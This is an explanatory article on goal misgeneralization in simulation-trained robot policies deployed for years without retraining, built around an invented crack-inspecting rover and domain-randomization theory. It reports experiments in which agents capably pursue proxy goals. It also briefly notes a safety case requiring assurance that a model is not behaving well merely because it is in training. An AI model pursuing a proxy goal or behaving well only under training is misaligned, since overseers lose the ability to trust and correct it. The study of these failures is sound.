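# Goal robustness of simulation-trained policies in long deployments without corrective feedback

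## What is asked of a policy that nobody will correct

Goal robustness is the degree to which a trained system keeps pursuing the outcome its designers intended when conditions differ from those of its training. The problem arises in all machine learning, but it is most serious for robots and other controllers that engineers train in simulation and then deploy out of reach, such as on the seabed, in a desert or in orbit. These machines may run for months or years without anyone scoring them, retraining them or switching them off.

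The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward. This produces a policy, a function that maps what an agent observes, and sometimes what it remembers, to its next action. During training, a simulator replaces the real world and computes the consequences of each action. Engineers can run thousands of copies of the simulator at once without breaking anything.

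In an invented example, a rover has to photograph cracked panels on a remote solar farm for three years. Its designers train it in a simulator where the cracks are nearly always at the ends of the rows. The reward correctly gives one point for the first usable photograph of each cracked panel, wherever the panel stands. But a policy that just drives to the row ends and photographs the cracks there also collects nearly all the points. "Go to the row end" is a proxy goal, an objective other than the intended one that leads to nearly the same behaviour during training. The training scores will be much the same whether the rover has learned the proxy goal or the intended one.

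### Levels, returns and horizons

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used the usual set-up on a small scale. They trained agents in eight-by-eight mazes. Each episode puts the agent in a new maze with a goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earns a reward of +1 and ends the episode, while each move that doesn't reach it earns −0.1. The episode ends after 200 steps even if the agent hasn't reached the object. This 200-step limit is the horizon, the number of steps over which the policy acts without a reset.

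Each maze is a level, meaning one fully specified version of the environment. A level for the rover fixes the layout of the farm, the places of the cracks, the grip of the ground, the weather and the condition of the motors. The return of a policy π in a level θ is the reward it can expect to collect there, with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, slightly simplified, with r for the reward at each step and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1:

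V(π; θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Regret is the shortfall from the best return that any policy could reach in the same level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′

On hard levels, return can be low without regret being high. In thick fog, for example, no policy can photograph much, so both are low. High regret means that another policy would have earned a much higher return on the same level.

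Designers train a policy on levels drawn from some distribution, and standard methods maximize its average return over that distribution. In domain randomization, the designers draw the simulator's physical or visual parameters, such as friction, motor strength, and lighting, at random. The levels in deployment come from a different distribution, and this difference is called distribution shift.

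The shift most dangerous to the goal is from a training distribution with hardly any distinguishing levels to a deployment with many. A distinguishing level is one where pursuing a proxy goal scores badly on the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which usually lies in the top-left corner. In most of these mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same path, but a maze with the cheese elsewhere is a distinguishing level. Suppose that in 99 of every 100 simulated levels, all the cracks lie at row ends. If returns range from 0 to 1, a rover that visits only row ends loses at most 0.01 in average return, which the ordinary noise of training can easily hide.

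### Failing capably

A policy can fail in new conditions in two different ways, and one experiment produced both. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This was a capability failure, because the policy no longer acted competently towards any goal. When they left the view alone and replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered neatly around obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert and lost points at each stop. Its observations included past reward, so it had the information it needed to tell that the order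 was wrong.

The second result is goal misgeneralization, in which the policy still acts capably in new conditions but pursues a proxy goal. The training reward was correct, which separates this failure from specification gaming, where the designers reward the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues also require that the policy be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of capability. Their definition requires only behaviour that can be described as performing some other task well, not an inner representation of a goal or a "desire". Turning such descriptions into a formal test is a separate problem.

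*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) suggests two preconditions for the failure it describes. Its best-known example is an agent that ran past a coin to reach the end of a video-game level. Training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. These conditions do not guarantee that the policy will learn the proxy. Simulation easily meets both, however, and common simulation practice makes the first more likely. If the designers vary the mud, the light and the motor strength until the rover drives well anywhere, but leave the cracks in the same places, the rover can drive skillfully to the wrong place in any of those conditions.

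Brown and Young tested whether agents act erratically in unfamiliar surroundings. They trained 108 agents, each to seek one object or two in succession, and then put them in mazes containing pairs of objects. Many of the 276 pairings were new to every agent. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. On pairings held back from the fit, the scores predicted the more frequent choice about 90% of the time. The training reward had not determined those choices. These are toy mazes and the objects differ only in shape and colour, but the result is evidence against expecting erratic behaviour to expose a policy with the wrong goal.

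A policy that fails while keeping its skills can also do more harm than one that loses them. In the sphere experiment, standing still or moving at random usually scored 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert scored far below zero. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent can use its skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas an incapable one threatens only accidents. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that pursuing a fixed, wrongly specified objective tends towards catastrophe when capabilities are sufficiently advanced, though they grant that most known examples have been benign. They write about objectives that designers got wrong, but a frozen policy with a proxy goal is in much the same position, since its objective is also wrong and will stay so.

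This ranking concerns worst cases, and it can reverse for a machine with limited abilities. A rover that loses its footing and rolls onto a row of panels does more damage in a minute than one that drives to the wrong places for a year. The proxy-seeking rover is troublesome because it looks healthy. Its battery is charged, its wheels turn and its pictures are sharp. It is supposed to photograph only cracked panels, so whoever opens the archive after three years will take the lack of pictures from mid-row to mean that the panels there are intact.

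The 2022 experiments are little help in estimating how often to expect this. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, and that the idea of goal misgeneralization does not predict which of two goals consistent with training a run will produce.

### What corrective feedback does

The rover's cameras and wheel encoders feed the policy at every step, so it can see a rock and steer round it. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a monograph on machines that act in the physical world, separates this control feedback, which corrects the current interaction, from learning, which changes future behaviour. Corrective feedback here means the reward, retraining or human intervention that can change what a policy does after deployment. It normally has three functions: revealing errors, changing the policy and stopping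 the machine.

All three appear in the monograph's example of a laboratory fleet whose robots open vials. After a software update, caps begin to slip. Engineers notice because they compare the updated robots with others still on the old release. They halt the rollout, take the affected robots out of service, and then restore the earlier configuration. Any revised policy has to pass new physical trials before it replaces the old one.

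Correcting a policy starts with revealing its error, which is hard to do outside the simulator. The rover's simulator awards points by checking a list of every cracked panel. The real farm has no such list, and making one is the rover's task. Even a rover with the computing power to retrain itself would therefore have no reward to train on, unless someone walked the rows and told it what it had missed.

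An illustrative calculation from the same monograph shows how much success depends on detecting failures. A procedure of fifty independent steps, each with a 98% chance of success, succeeds as a whole only 36% of the time. If the machine detects 90% of its failed steps and repairs 80% of those on board, the figure rises to 76%. If it detects none, the figure stays at 36%, however good its repairs are. A slipped cap at least leaves a trace in the sensors, but arriving at a row end is not a failure by the standard of a policy that pursues row ends.

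Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed systems for goal misgeneralization, but note that even after monitoring finds a problem, someone must still work out how to retrain the model. Retraining can also teach the policy the wrong behavior. The Physical Intelligence Team warns that a policy that learns from every deviation may learn to compensate for a deteriorating machine that should be repaired instead.

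Stopping the machine requires the least knowledge, because an operator only has to recognize that the rover is doing something wrong, without knowing what it should do instead. But a halt only limits future damage and does not undo past damage. In the vial laboratory, a spilled sample stays lost even after the engineers have restored the software.

### The low-stakes argument, and the premise that fails

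There is a good argument that corrective feedback repairs goal misgeneralization, even if nobody foresaw the proxy. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that one cares only about average behaviour over a period much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain. If conditions change and a distinguishing level turns up, the policy follows its proxy and does badly for a while. The new experience then goes into training, where the behaviour receives a low reward, and the policy shifts towards the intended goal. The total harm is small because each bad decision does little harm and the policy has time to make only a few. The designers therefore need a good reward, but they do not need to anticipate every situation.

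Christiano also gives a formal version. Let the system produce an output yₜ at each of T steps. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the whole run if the system outputs y at step t and does what its designers intend at every later step. Let ρ be the largest difference that a single output can make to this value, and let k be the latency, the number of steps before retraining on the latest data takes effect. Write y*ₜ for the output of an aligned system, one that acts as intended. Then Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) equals Uₜ(yₜ), because both describe a run in which the actual system acts up to step t and an aligned one takes over. When one adds up the losses at each step, the intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the total shortfall of the run is exactly the sum of the single-step losses:

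total loss = Σ [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)]

Online learning theory bounds sums like this. For convex training problems, gradient descent keeps the total loss within O(ρk√T). This bound grows more slowly than T, so the loss per decision shrinks as the run goes on. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano expects something similar to hold on heuristic grounds and says he would revise that view if experiments contradicted it.

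Without feedback, the premise about k fails. As a rough example, suppose the rover makes one decision a day, each worth at most one unit, over 1,095 days. If engineers could retrain it weekly, ρk√T would be 7 × 33, or about 232 units, ignoring the constant hidden by the O notation. If they never retrain it, k is at least as long as the mission, and the same expression exceeds 36,000. The rover can lose at most 1,095 units, by wasting every day, so the bound no longer rules out any possible loss.

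A single day's error, such as a missed panel, still does little damage. But decisions are low stakes only if errors are also corrected soon, and without feedback they aren't. The rover makes the same error every day, so the errors no longer average out.

A more recent argument relies on continued training in the same way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a language-model agent doing AI research inside a company is safe. The agent works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, for instance 12 hours, after which the developers reset everything. One of the argument's four key claims is that the agent's error rate will not drift past an acceptable level during deployment, because retraining continues throughout on the same reward as before. Buhl and colleagues say that this claim fails in a high-stakes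 setting, where even a few errors can do great harm and the developer therefore cannot rely on online training to correct them. The developer would then need guarantees about how the model behaves after training ends, including a guarantee that it was not behaving well merely because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues consider these guarantees much harder to defend. A rover is far simpler than their agent, its individual errors do little harm, and nobody suspects that it behaves well only because it is in training. But it has neither the retraining nor the regular reset, so any claim about its third year has to rest on evidence gathered before it leaves.

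### Four ways deployment departs from training

That evidence comes from the simulator and from whatever field trials the designers can afford. Deployment conditions can differ from those tested in four ways, some of which give more warning than others.

The earliest is a gap between simulation and reality that is present on the first day. The Physical Intelligence Team divide it by source. The simulated dynamics may be wrong (friction, backlash, delays in the motors), or the simulated observations may be. Depth sensors, for example, are known to drop out on shiny surfaces, which is a problem on a solar farm. Training may not cover the objects and starting positions that the robot actually meets. Or the simulated measure of success may be wrong, as when a check passes a part because it was inserted to the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. This last fault is a bad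 reward, so it falls outside goal misgeneralization. Errors in dynamics and observation mostly threaten capability. They add to the sim-to-real gap, which is how much less value a policy achieves in the real environment than the best policy for that environment would. Where training coverage is missing, a proxy can differ from the goal, for example if the real cracks lie mid-row from the start. A week's trial on site can expose a first-day gap while the engineers are still there.

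Slow change gives no such opportunity. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of models that run on robots' own hardware, describes a "stationarity fallacy" in which the model stays mostly fixed while sensor noise varies with temperature, motor output falls as the battery discharges, and calibration shifts with vibration and wear. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), Sagar and Senanayake report simulations in which one frozen three-billion-parameter policy lifted an object in 100% of trials with cool motors, 40% with hot motors and 17% under low supply voltage. They also cite a real two-armed robot whose success rate had dropped sharply when its developers retested it some weeks after training. The developers blamed wear in a few joints.

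Three years is also long by the field's standards. *Physical AI* (2026), a separate survey with the same main title, notes that most benchmarks last seconds or minutes and that reliability on one timescale does not guarantee it on another. Among longer runs, it cites STRANDS, a project whose robots logged a total of 104 days of autonomous operation over four deployments. That is less than a tenth of the rover's mission, and the systems improved during service, so the runs may not be evidence about policies left unchanged.

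A sudden change can damage the machine. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), a four-legged robot under an ordinary controller became unstable when five of its joints degraded at once, which is a plain case of capability failure. A controller that received the condition of each joint as an input kept the robot walking. A sudden change can also leave the machine intact but alter what its goal requires. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to arrange a woman's social life. Her friends always met in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" were the same task until the pandemic. They point out that training always holds countless features fixed, any of which may change later. The rover's equivalent is a hailstorm that cracks panels all along the rows in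 an afternoon but leaves the rover undamaged.

Finally, the policy's own actions change the situations it meets. Small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations, where further mistakes are more likely. The Physical Intelligence Team cite a result for policies that learn by copying an expert. If such a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, its performance over T steps can fall short of the expert's by an amount that grows as T²ε, so doubling the length of a run may quadruple the shortfall. This bound does not directly apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which practises in situations its own actions create. However, a one-day training episode gives the policy no practice with the situations it would meet on day 400.

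A policy's success can also change the conditions it operates in. Shah and colleagues built a small world in which an agent earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are left standing. The agent learned without resets. At first it chopped so badly that any improvement increased its reward, so its experience gave it no way to distinguish chopping sustainably from chopping as fast as possible. Once it became good at chopping, it stripped most of its worlds bare, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. Its recovery depended on continued feedback. If its designers had frozen the policy at its first peak of reward, it would presumably have kept cutting down every tree that grew.

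The rover faces a subtler version of this. In simulation, each day starts on a fresh farm with new cracks at the row ends. On the real farm, each crack needs photographing only once, so a rover that works well uses up the cracks at the row ends. Over the months, a growing share of the remaining cracks lie in the middle of the rows, which moves the rover into distinguishing levels.

Most of the measurements above concern capability. Worn joints and hot motors make a policy clumsy, but none of these studies tested whether it still pursued the right goal. Whether a change threatens the goal depends on whether it makes the goal and the proxy diverge, which cannot be judged from how large or sudden the change is. Losing a wheel motor, for example, severely impairs the rover's driving but does not change where the cracks are.

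### The rover's specification

Designers can write down most of what matters before training starts. The sheet below is an example for the invented rover and farm, which has 100 rows of 50 panels each.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Intended goal | Photograph every cracked panel, wherever it stands in its row, within 30 days of its cracking |
| Training reward | One point for the first usable photograph of each cracked panel, according to the simulator's own list of cracks |
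| Known proxies | Go to the row end; go to the metal post that marks the row end |
| Conditions on the first day | Ground friction, motor delay, glare and camera alignment that differ from the simulator's |
| Slow changes | Dust on the lens, worn wheels, a battery down to 70% of its capacity, seasons from −10 °C to 45 °C |
| Sudden changes | Loss of one of six wheel motors; hail that cracks panels anywhere in a row |
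| Changes the rover causes | Ruts in the lanes; a shrinking stock of unphotographed cracks at row ends |
| Duration | 1,095 days without a reset, after training episodes of one simulated day |
| Remaining feedback | On-board sensors only. No reward, no retraining and no operator; the photographs stay on board until the end. Rules installed before departure may stop the rover |
| Measure of success | Share of cracked panels photographed in time, counted separately for row ends and for the rest of the row |

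The list of proxies is surely incomplete. It includes the end post because a rover that heads for row ends and one that heads for posts behave identically until somebody moves a post. There may be other such features that no designer has thought of.

The last line has a separate count because a pooled figure would hide the failure. In a year when 95% of cracks form at row ends, a rover that inspects only row ends can score 95%. Only 200 of the 5,000 panels stand there, so if hail then cracks panels evenly across the farm, the same rover will photograph about 4% of the new damage, even though it drives as well as before.

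## Choosing what to randomize in the simulator

Many entries on the rover's sheet are quantities whose values the designers cannot know in advance, such as the grip of the ground or the delay in a motor. Domain randomization handles this by training the policy in many versions of the simulator, in the hope that the real farm will behave like one of them. It has worked well for physical uncertainty, and since 2021 there has been a theory of when it should work. A three-year deployment violates several of the theory's assumptions, and how it violates them affects what else the designers should vary.

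### The procedure

For the rover, the standard procedure has four steps:

1. Calibrate the simulator. Engineers drive the real rover over test ground, log its commands and movements, and adjust the simulator until it reproduces the log. The usual name for this is system identification.
2. Choose parameters and ranges. Each quantity that the measurements leave uncertain gets a range, usually around its measured value.
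3. Sample a version for each episode. At the start of every simulated day, the training program draws a value for each parameter and holds it until the day ends.
4. Train a policy with memory. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return across the versions. The memory, typically a recurrent neural network, lets the policy's actions depend on what has happened so far in the episode.

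In 2017, Tobin and colleagues randomized the appearance of simulated scenes. They trained object detectors on crude computer-generated images with random lighting, textures and camera positions, and the detectors then worked on real images. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) applied randomization to physics. The team varied 95 parameters while a simulated arm learned to push a puck to a target, including the mass of each link of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. The policy then did about as well on a real arm as in simulation, with no further training. OpenAI later used the method on a five-fingered robot hand that turns a block to a requested orientation. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that OpenAI's computers generated about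 two years of simulated experience per hour.

Since then, practice has changed mostly in the first two steps. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), calls system identification crucial to successful transfer and notes a trend towards repeating it with data from each round of real trials. Software now sets many of the ranges, for example by widening them step by step as the policy succeeds. By October 2026, the survey *Physical AI* described a combined approach that uses real data for the dominant parameters and randomization for the remaining uncertainty. In one of its examples, a humanoid trained with control delays ranging from 0 to 100 milliseconds and with its centre of mass shifted by up to 3 cm.

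Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe ends with a test in the real environment, after which the engineers adjust the simulator and train again. For the rover, the engineers can repeat this loop only before departure.

### How much to measure and how widely to vary

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) examined how much a policy gains from scarce time on the real machine. The "robot" was a simulated pendulum whose mass and length the learner did not know. The returns are negative because they add up penalties, so values nearer zero are better. Policies trained on a wrong guess of the mass and length, with no measurements, scored about −770. Ten short measurement runs raised this to −344, while training across the whole plausible range of masses and lengths, which included the true values, raised it only to −749. With any measurements at all, the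 best policy was always the one trained at the estimated values alone, and training across the widest ranges instead lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that a policy trained for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on each of them. This may be partly because the policies appear to have had no memory, so they could not record how the pendulum had responded so far. Rizvi and Tomar also restrict the finding to cases like theirs, where the simulator has the right equations and only two unknown numbers. If the simulator leaves out something like backlash in the gears, measuring the mass won't correct the omission, and wide ranges may then be worth the loss in performance. A pendulum that never wears out is also the most favourable case for narrow ranges.

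Randomization protects against the variation that designers put in. *GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for balancing a pole on a simulated drone, one trained with fixed physics and one with mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the policy trained with randomization earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for the other. Its reward during training was slightly lower (398 against 428). But training and testing both took place in simulation, and the test varied the same kinds of parameters as the training.

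The right width of randomization differs between parameters. In OpenAI's simulator, the size of the block varied by only 5%, the masses by 50%, and the damping of the joints from 0.3 to 3 times its calibrated value. The designers also withheld the readings of the hand's touch sensors from the policy, because these shift with air pressure and temperature in ways that Andrychowicz and colleagues found too hard to simulate. The rover's designers have even more reason to withhold such readings, because a sensor that ages in ways the simulator cannot reproduce will give the policy unfamiliar readings for years. Aljalbout and colleagues note that depth images usually transfer better than colour images, but this may not hold among glass panels.

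*SPiDR* (2025) points out that a policy trained to respect safety constraints across randomized simulators may still violate them in the real environment. If the rover must never tilt beyond 25 degrees, a good average over simulated slopes does not guarantee that it will stay within that limit.

### Why memory lets a policy identify its environment

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, model the simulator as a set of M environments. All of them share the same states, actions and reward, and differ only in how the state responds to an action. One of the M is the real environment, but the designers do not know which. Training draws one at random, all with equal probability, and keeps it for an episode of H steps. The domain randomization policy is then whichever policy has the highest average return over the M environments, and it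 may use everything that has happened in the episode so far. Its sim-to-real gap is

Gap(π) = max V(π′; real) − V(π; real), with the maximum over all policies π′

Chen and colleagues measure the policy's regret in the one environment where it will work. Aljalbout and colleagues use a similar name, "performance gap", for the difference between one policy's scores in simulation and in reality. A rover that visits only row ends and scores equally badly on the simulated and real farms has a performance gap of zero, but every crack it misses on the real farm counts toward its regret.

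Memory matters because different environments can look the same. Suppose the set contains one farm with gravel lanes and one with clay lanes of the same colour. A policy without memory has to brake the same way on both, so it brakes either too early on gravel or too late on clay, and it repeats that error at every stop for three years. A policy with memory can brake once, observe how far the rover slid, and brake correctly from then on. Only the contents of its memory change, while its weights stay frozen. This adaptation relies on how the ground responded rather than on reward, so it remains possible after all corrective feedback has stopped.

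Chen and colleagues bound the gap without needing to know what the trained policy does. They construct a simpler base policy and show that it loses at most C in each of the M environments. The domain randomization policy has the lowest average loss, so that average is also at most C and its total loss is at most M × C. Because no loss is negative, the gap, which is its loss in the real environment, cannot exceed that total.

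When every pair of candidate environments differs clearly somewhere, the base policy visits the places where they differ, rules out the candidates that don't fit, and then acts optimally for the one left. It loses reward only while identifying the environment. This loss still grows slowly with H, because a longer run requires more certainty before the policy commits.

When environments can be nearly alike, the policy may never identify which one it is in. A rough argument shows where the square root in the resulting bound comes from. Suppose acting for the wrong one of two farms loses a small amount Δ per step. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² steps, for a total loss of about 1/Δ. If Δ is so small that the run's H steps are not enough, the mistake lasts for the whole run, but the total loss is only ΔH. The worst case is when these two losses are equal, at Δ = 1/√H, which gives a loss of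 √H.

The table gives the bounds. D is the diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the best route. S is the number of states, and δ measures how far apart the environments are. The last column evaluates only the terms in H, at H = 1,000,000.

| Condition | Gap | Terms in H alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any two environments differ by at least δ somewhere | At most of order D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ | 2,600 |
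| Environments may be nearly alike | At most of order D √(M³ H log(MH)) | 3,700 |
| Nearly alike, and any policy whatever, in the worst case | At least of order √(DMH) | 1,000 |
| Some states cannot be reached again | Of order H in the worst case | 1,000,000 |

The last row gives no protection, because no policy can lose more than H in total. The other rows are encouraging because when total loss grows like √H, the average loss per step shrinks as the run gets longer.

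The dependence on M is much less encouraging. With 100 versions of the simulator, M³ is a million and the bound in the second row exceeds four million, which is more than the rover could lose by standing still. Even with D = 1, that bound would be uninformative until H passed about 20 million steps. The theorems are therefore better evidence about how loss grows with time than about how large it will be for a given machine.

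Friction and damping vary continuously, so a realistic set of environments is infinite. Chen and colleagues obtain a √H bound for this case too, provided that environments close to the real one give the policy similar returns. But they divide by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real environment. If the designers double the ranges of ten independent parameters, that probability can fall by a factor of about 1,000, and the bound grows accordingly. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) points out that the known bounds also require a finite set of actions, while most robots have continuous ones. OpenAI's hand meets this requirement because its designers divided each movement into 11 steps.

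### Fitting the distribution to logged data

Offline domain randomization uses data that engineers have already recorded on the real machine, which uniform ranges ignore. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) studies a version that starts from a log of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The method fits a bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters, choosing the centre and spread that make the logged transitions most probable. Training then samples simulator parameters from that distribution.

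Their main result is that, as the log grows, the fitted distribution converges on the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero, provided the log covers situations that reveal those parameters. If the rover never brakes during the test drives, the method cannot distinguish gravel from clay, and it converges only to the set of parameters that fit the log equally well. If the real machine lies outside the simulated family, the method converges to the best fit within that family.

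The averaging argument shows how convergence of the distribution could narrow the sim-to-real gap, although convergence alone does not prove that it does. If half the probability falls on the real environment, the policy's loss there can be at most 2C, instead of 100C for a hundred equally likely versions. Fickinger and colleagues also tighten the original bound for clearly different environments, reducing its growth from log³H to log H. At a million steps, this lowers the 2,600 in the table's first row to about 14, although the factor M³ remains. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) also credits Fujinami and colleagues with a result on how efficiently domain randomization uses samples in the long run for systems with linear dynamics.

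A distribution fitted closely to the test drives describes the rover as it was that week, which is a danger in a three-year mission. The more data the engineers collect that week, the more narrowly training concentrates on new wheels and a fresh battery, and the less it covers worn ones. The pendulum result has the same limitation, since its narrow ranges worked better on a machine that stayed as the researchers had measured it. It seems better to use the logs only for the starting condition and to add the expected ageing to it. A few drives with worn wheels and an old battery would then be more useful than another week with new ones.

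### The assumptions over three years

The theory assumes that the real environment is among the simulated ones. Calibration makes this plausible for the first day of deployment. But Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and heat among the effects that simulators often omit or simplify, and say simulators rarely model batteries, whose voltage depends on load, temperature and age. Unless the designers add these effects, no version of the simulator represents a two-year-old rover. Randomizing over wider ranges helps with some of this. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends a wider range for joint friction because friction may change with wear. But wider physical ranges don't change where the cracks are, so the simulated set also has to include farms with cracks in the middle of the rows, often enough to affect the average.

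Reality also has to stay fixed for all H steps, but the rover's farm will change. Wear could be treated as part of the rover's state, governed by a law that never changes. That would satisfy this assumption but violate another, that the policy can get from any state to any other, because a worn wheel does not become new again.

The assumption of return is reasonable for the robot arms that Chen and colleagues have in mind, which can move back to an earlier position in constant time. It is doubtful for a rover that can roll into a ditch and whose rewards run out, since each crack earns a reward only once. Some irreversible changes are less harmful than the table's last row suggests. The wheels wear whichever lane the rover takes, so wear alone does not make one early choice disastrous. The dangerous cases are those where the policy must act before it has identified its environment and cannot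 undo the result. For example, driving into a wet lane can reveal whether it is clay, but the rover may get stuck there.

The reward must also be known, as it is in the simulator. On the real farm, the policy has only its memory of past observations. That is enough to identify slippery ground, but it may not be enough to detect a change in the distribution of cracks, because a rover that drives only to row ends collects no evidence about the middle of the rows. The theory covers such a change only if the set includes it and the trained policy has learned to check for it.

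Finally, the theory assumes that training finds the policy with the best possible average performance. Real training stops near that optimum, and the resulting policy may fall short only on the rare distinguishing levels.

### What it costs to keep up with a changing world

Of these assumptions, the fixed environment is the one that designers can most directly do something about. The following calculation is an illustration and not one of the theorems of Chen and colleagues. Let the rover make 1,000,000 decisions in three years, or about one every minute and a half. Let the world change L times, counting the arrival at the farm as the first change, and let the changes divide the mission into L equal stretches of H/L steps. If the policy identifies the new conditions after each change, and loses the square root of the stretch's length in doing so, the total is

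L × √(H/L) = √(LH)

Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 units for L = 1 and 10,000 for L = 100. With a hundred changes, the rover would face a new environment every eleven days and still lose only 1% of the million units at stake.

Wei and Luo (2021) prove a result of the same form in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*. Their algorithm needs no prior information about how often the world will change. Over T rounds, it falls short of the best sequence of policies by an amount of order √(LT), again with L = 1 for a world that stays the same. For gradual change they obtain Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3), where Δ is the sum of all the small changes in the reward that policies can obtain. With T = 1,000,000 and Δ = 1, this also comes to 10,000. A slow drift that adds up to one unit of reward per round can therefore reduce total reward as much as a hundred sudden changes.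 But their learner receives a reward after every round and needs it to detect changes. The rover could at best achieve something similar for changes that its sensors register, such as a longer braking distance.

The illustration also assumes that the policy identifies its environment again after each change. Standard training gives it no incentive to learn this. If friction stays constant throughout each simulated day, the policy can identify it in the first few minutes and never check again. The base policy of Chen and colleagues behaves this way when environments differ clearly, never reconsidering a candidate it has ruled out. Suppose the environment switches halfway through the mission to a candidate the policy has ruled out, and acting for the wrong environment adds 0.1 to the loss at each step. The loss is then 50,000, compared with about 1,400 for a policy that identifies the new conditions.

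### Changing parameters within an episode

It is still common to draw simulator parameters only once per episode. In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), the physical parameters of a walking humanoid and a wheeled robot change only between episodes, although random forces push on the wheeled robot's arm during an episode. Other designers mix the two schedules. *Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision* (2026) draws the robot's physical model once per episode, but draws motor delay and torque loss repeatedly while the robot is walking.

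In *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Morisawa and colleagues (2025) redrew the friction, damping and masses of a simulated life-sized humanoid every half-second on average, less than the duration of one leg swing. They found this "much more effective" than a single draw at the start. The real robot then crossed 25 m of paved street and 30 m of grass, and succeeded in six of nine indoor trials on mattresses, foam and blocks. Their ablations compare kinds of training terrain, so they do not show how much the faster schedule contributed.

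Singh and colleagues argue that real joint friction is more complicated than the simulator's formula, and that constantly redrawing the formula's parameters keeps the policy from relying on any one version of it. The policy had no memory of past observations, so it could not have been estimating the friction as it walked. It had learned a way of walking that tolerates a wide range of friction. The robot tended to fail when it stood on a slope for some time, and they suspect its posture changed too gradually for the policy to observe and correct. They had not trained it on slopes, so this is only a hint, but it is a worrying one for a machine that ages.

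How often the values change therefore determines what the policy learns. If the simulator draws a new value every half-second, events from a minute ago give no information about the current value, and the best policy is a cautious compromise across the possible values. For the policy to learn to identify its environment repeatedly, each value has to last long enough to be worth identifying and then change at a time the policy cannot predict.

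Wear raises a practical difficulty, because it hardly shows within one simulated day. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) provides a convenient formula for weakening motors, in which their strength decays exponentially from one episode to the next towards a lower limit. Applied to the rover's battery, with t in days and a lower limit of 70%, it could read

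capacity = 0.7 + 0.3 e^(−t/365)

This gives a capacity of 81% after one year and 71.5% after three. The capacity never falls by more than 0.08 percentage points in a day, so a policy trained on one-day episodes would not experience the decline. The designers can start each episode at a random age between zero and three years, so that the policy practises with old batteries as well as new ones. In some episodes, they can also make the rover age a hundred times too fast, so that a new battery drops to 93% in a day. A policy that copes with fast ageing may not cope with slow ageing, as the humanoid on the slope suggests, so some episodes should still use the natural speed.

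The following example plan for the rover uses invented figures. Real ones would come from measuring both new and worn parts.

| Quantity | Drawn at the start of the simulated day | Changed during the day |
|---|---|---|
| Ground grip | 0.5 to 1.2 times the measured value | New value in some lanes, and after rain |
| Battery | Capacity for a random age of 0 to 3 years | Ages at 1 to 100 times the natural speed |
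| Wheels | Radius and tread for the same age | Wear at the same speed as the battery |
| Motors | Strength 70% to 110%, delay 0 to 100 ms | Weaken as they heat up; in a few episodes one of the six fails |
| Dust on the lens | 0 to 40% of the light lost | Builds up slowly; rain removes some or all of it at a random time |

The battery and the wheels share one age in the simulator because they age together in reality. Sampling their ages independently would devote much of the training to combinations that will never occur, such as new wheels with a three-year-old battery.

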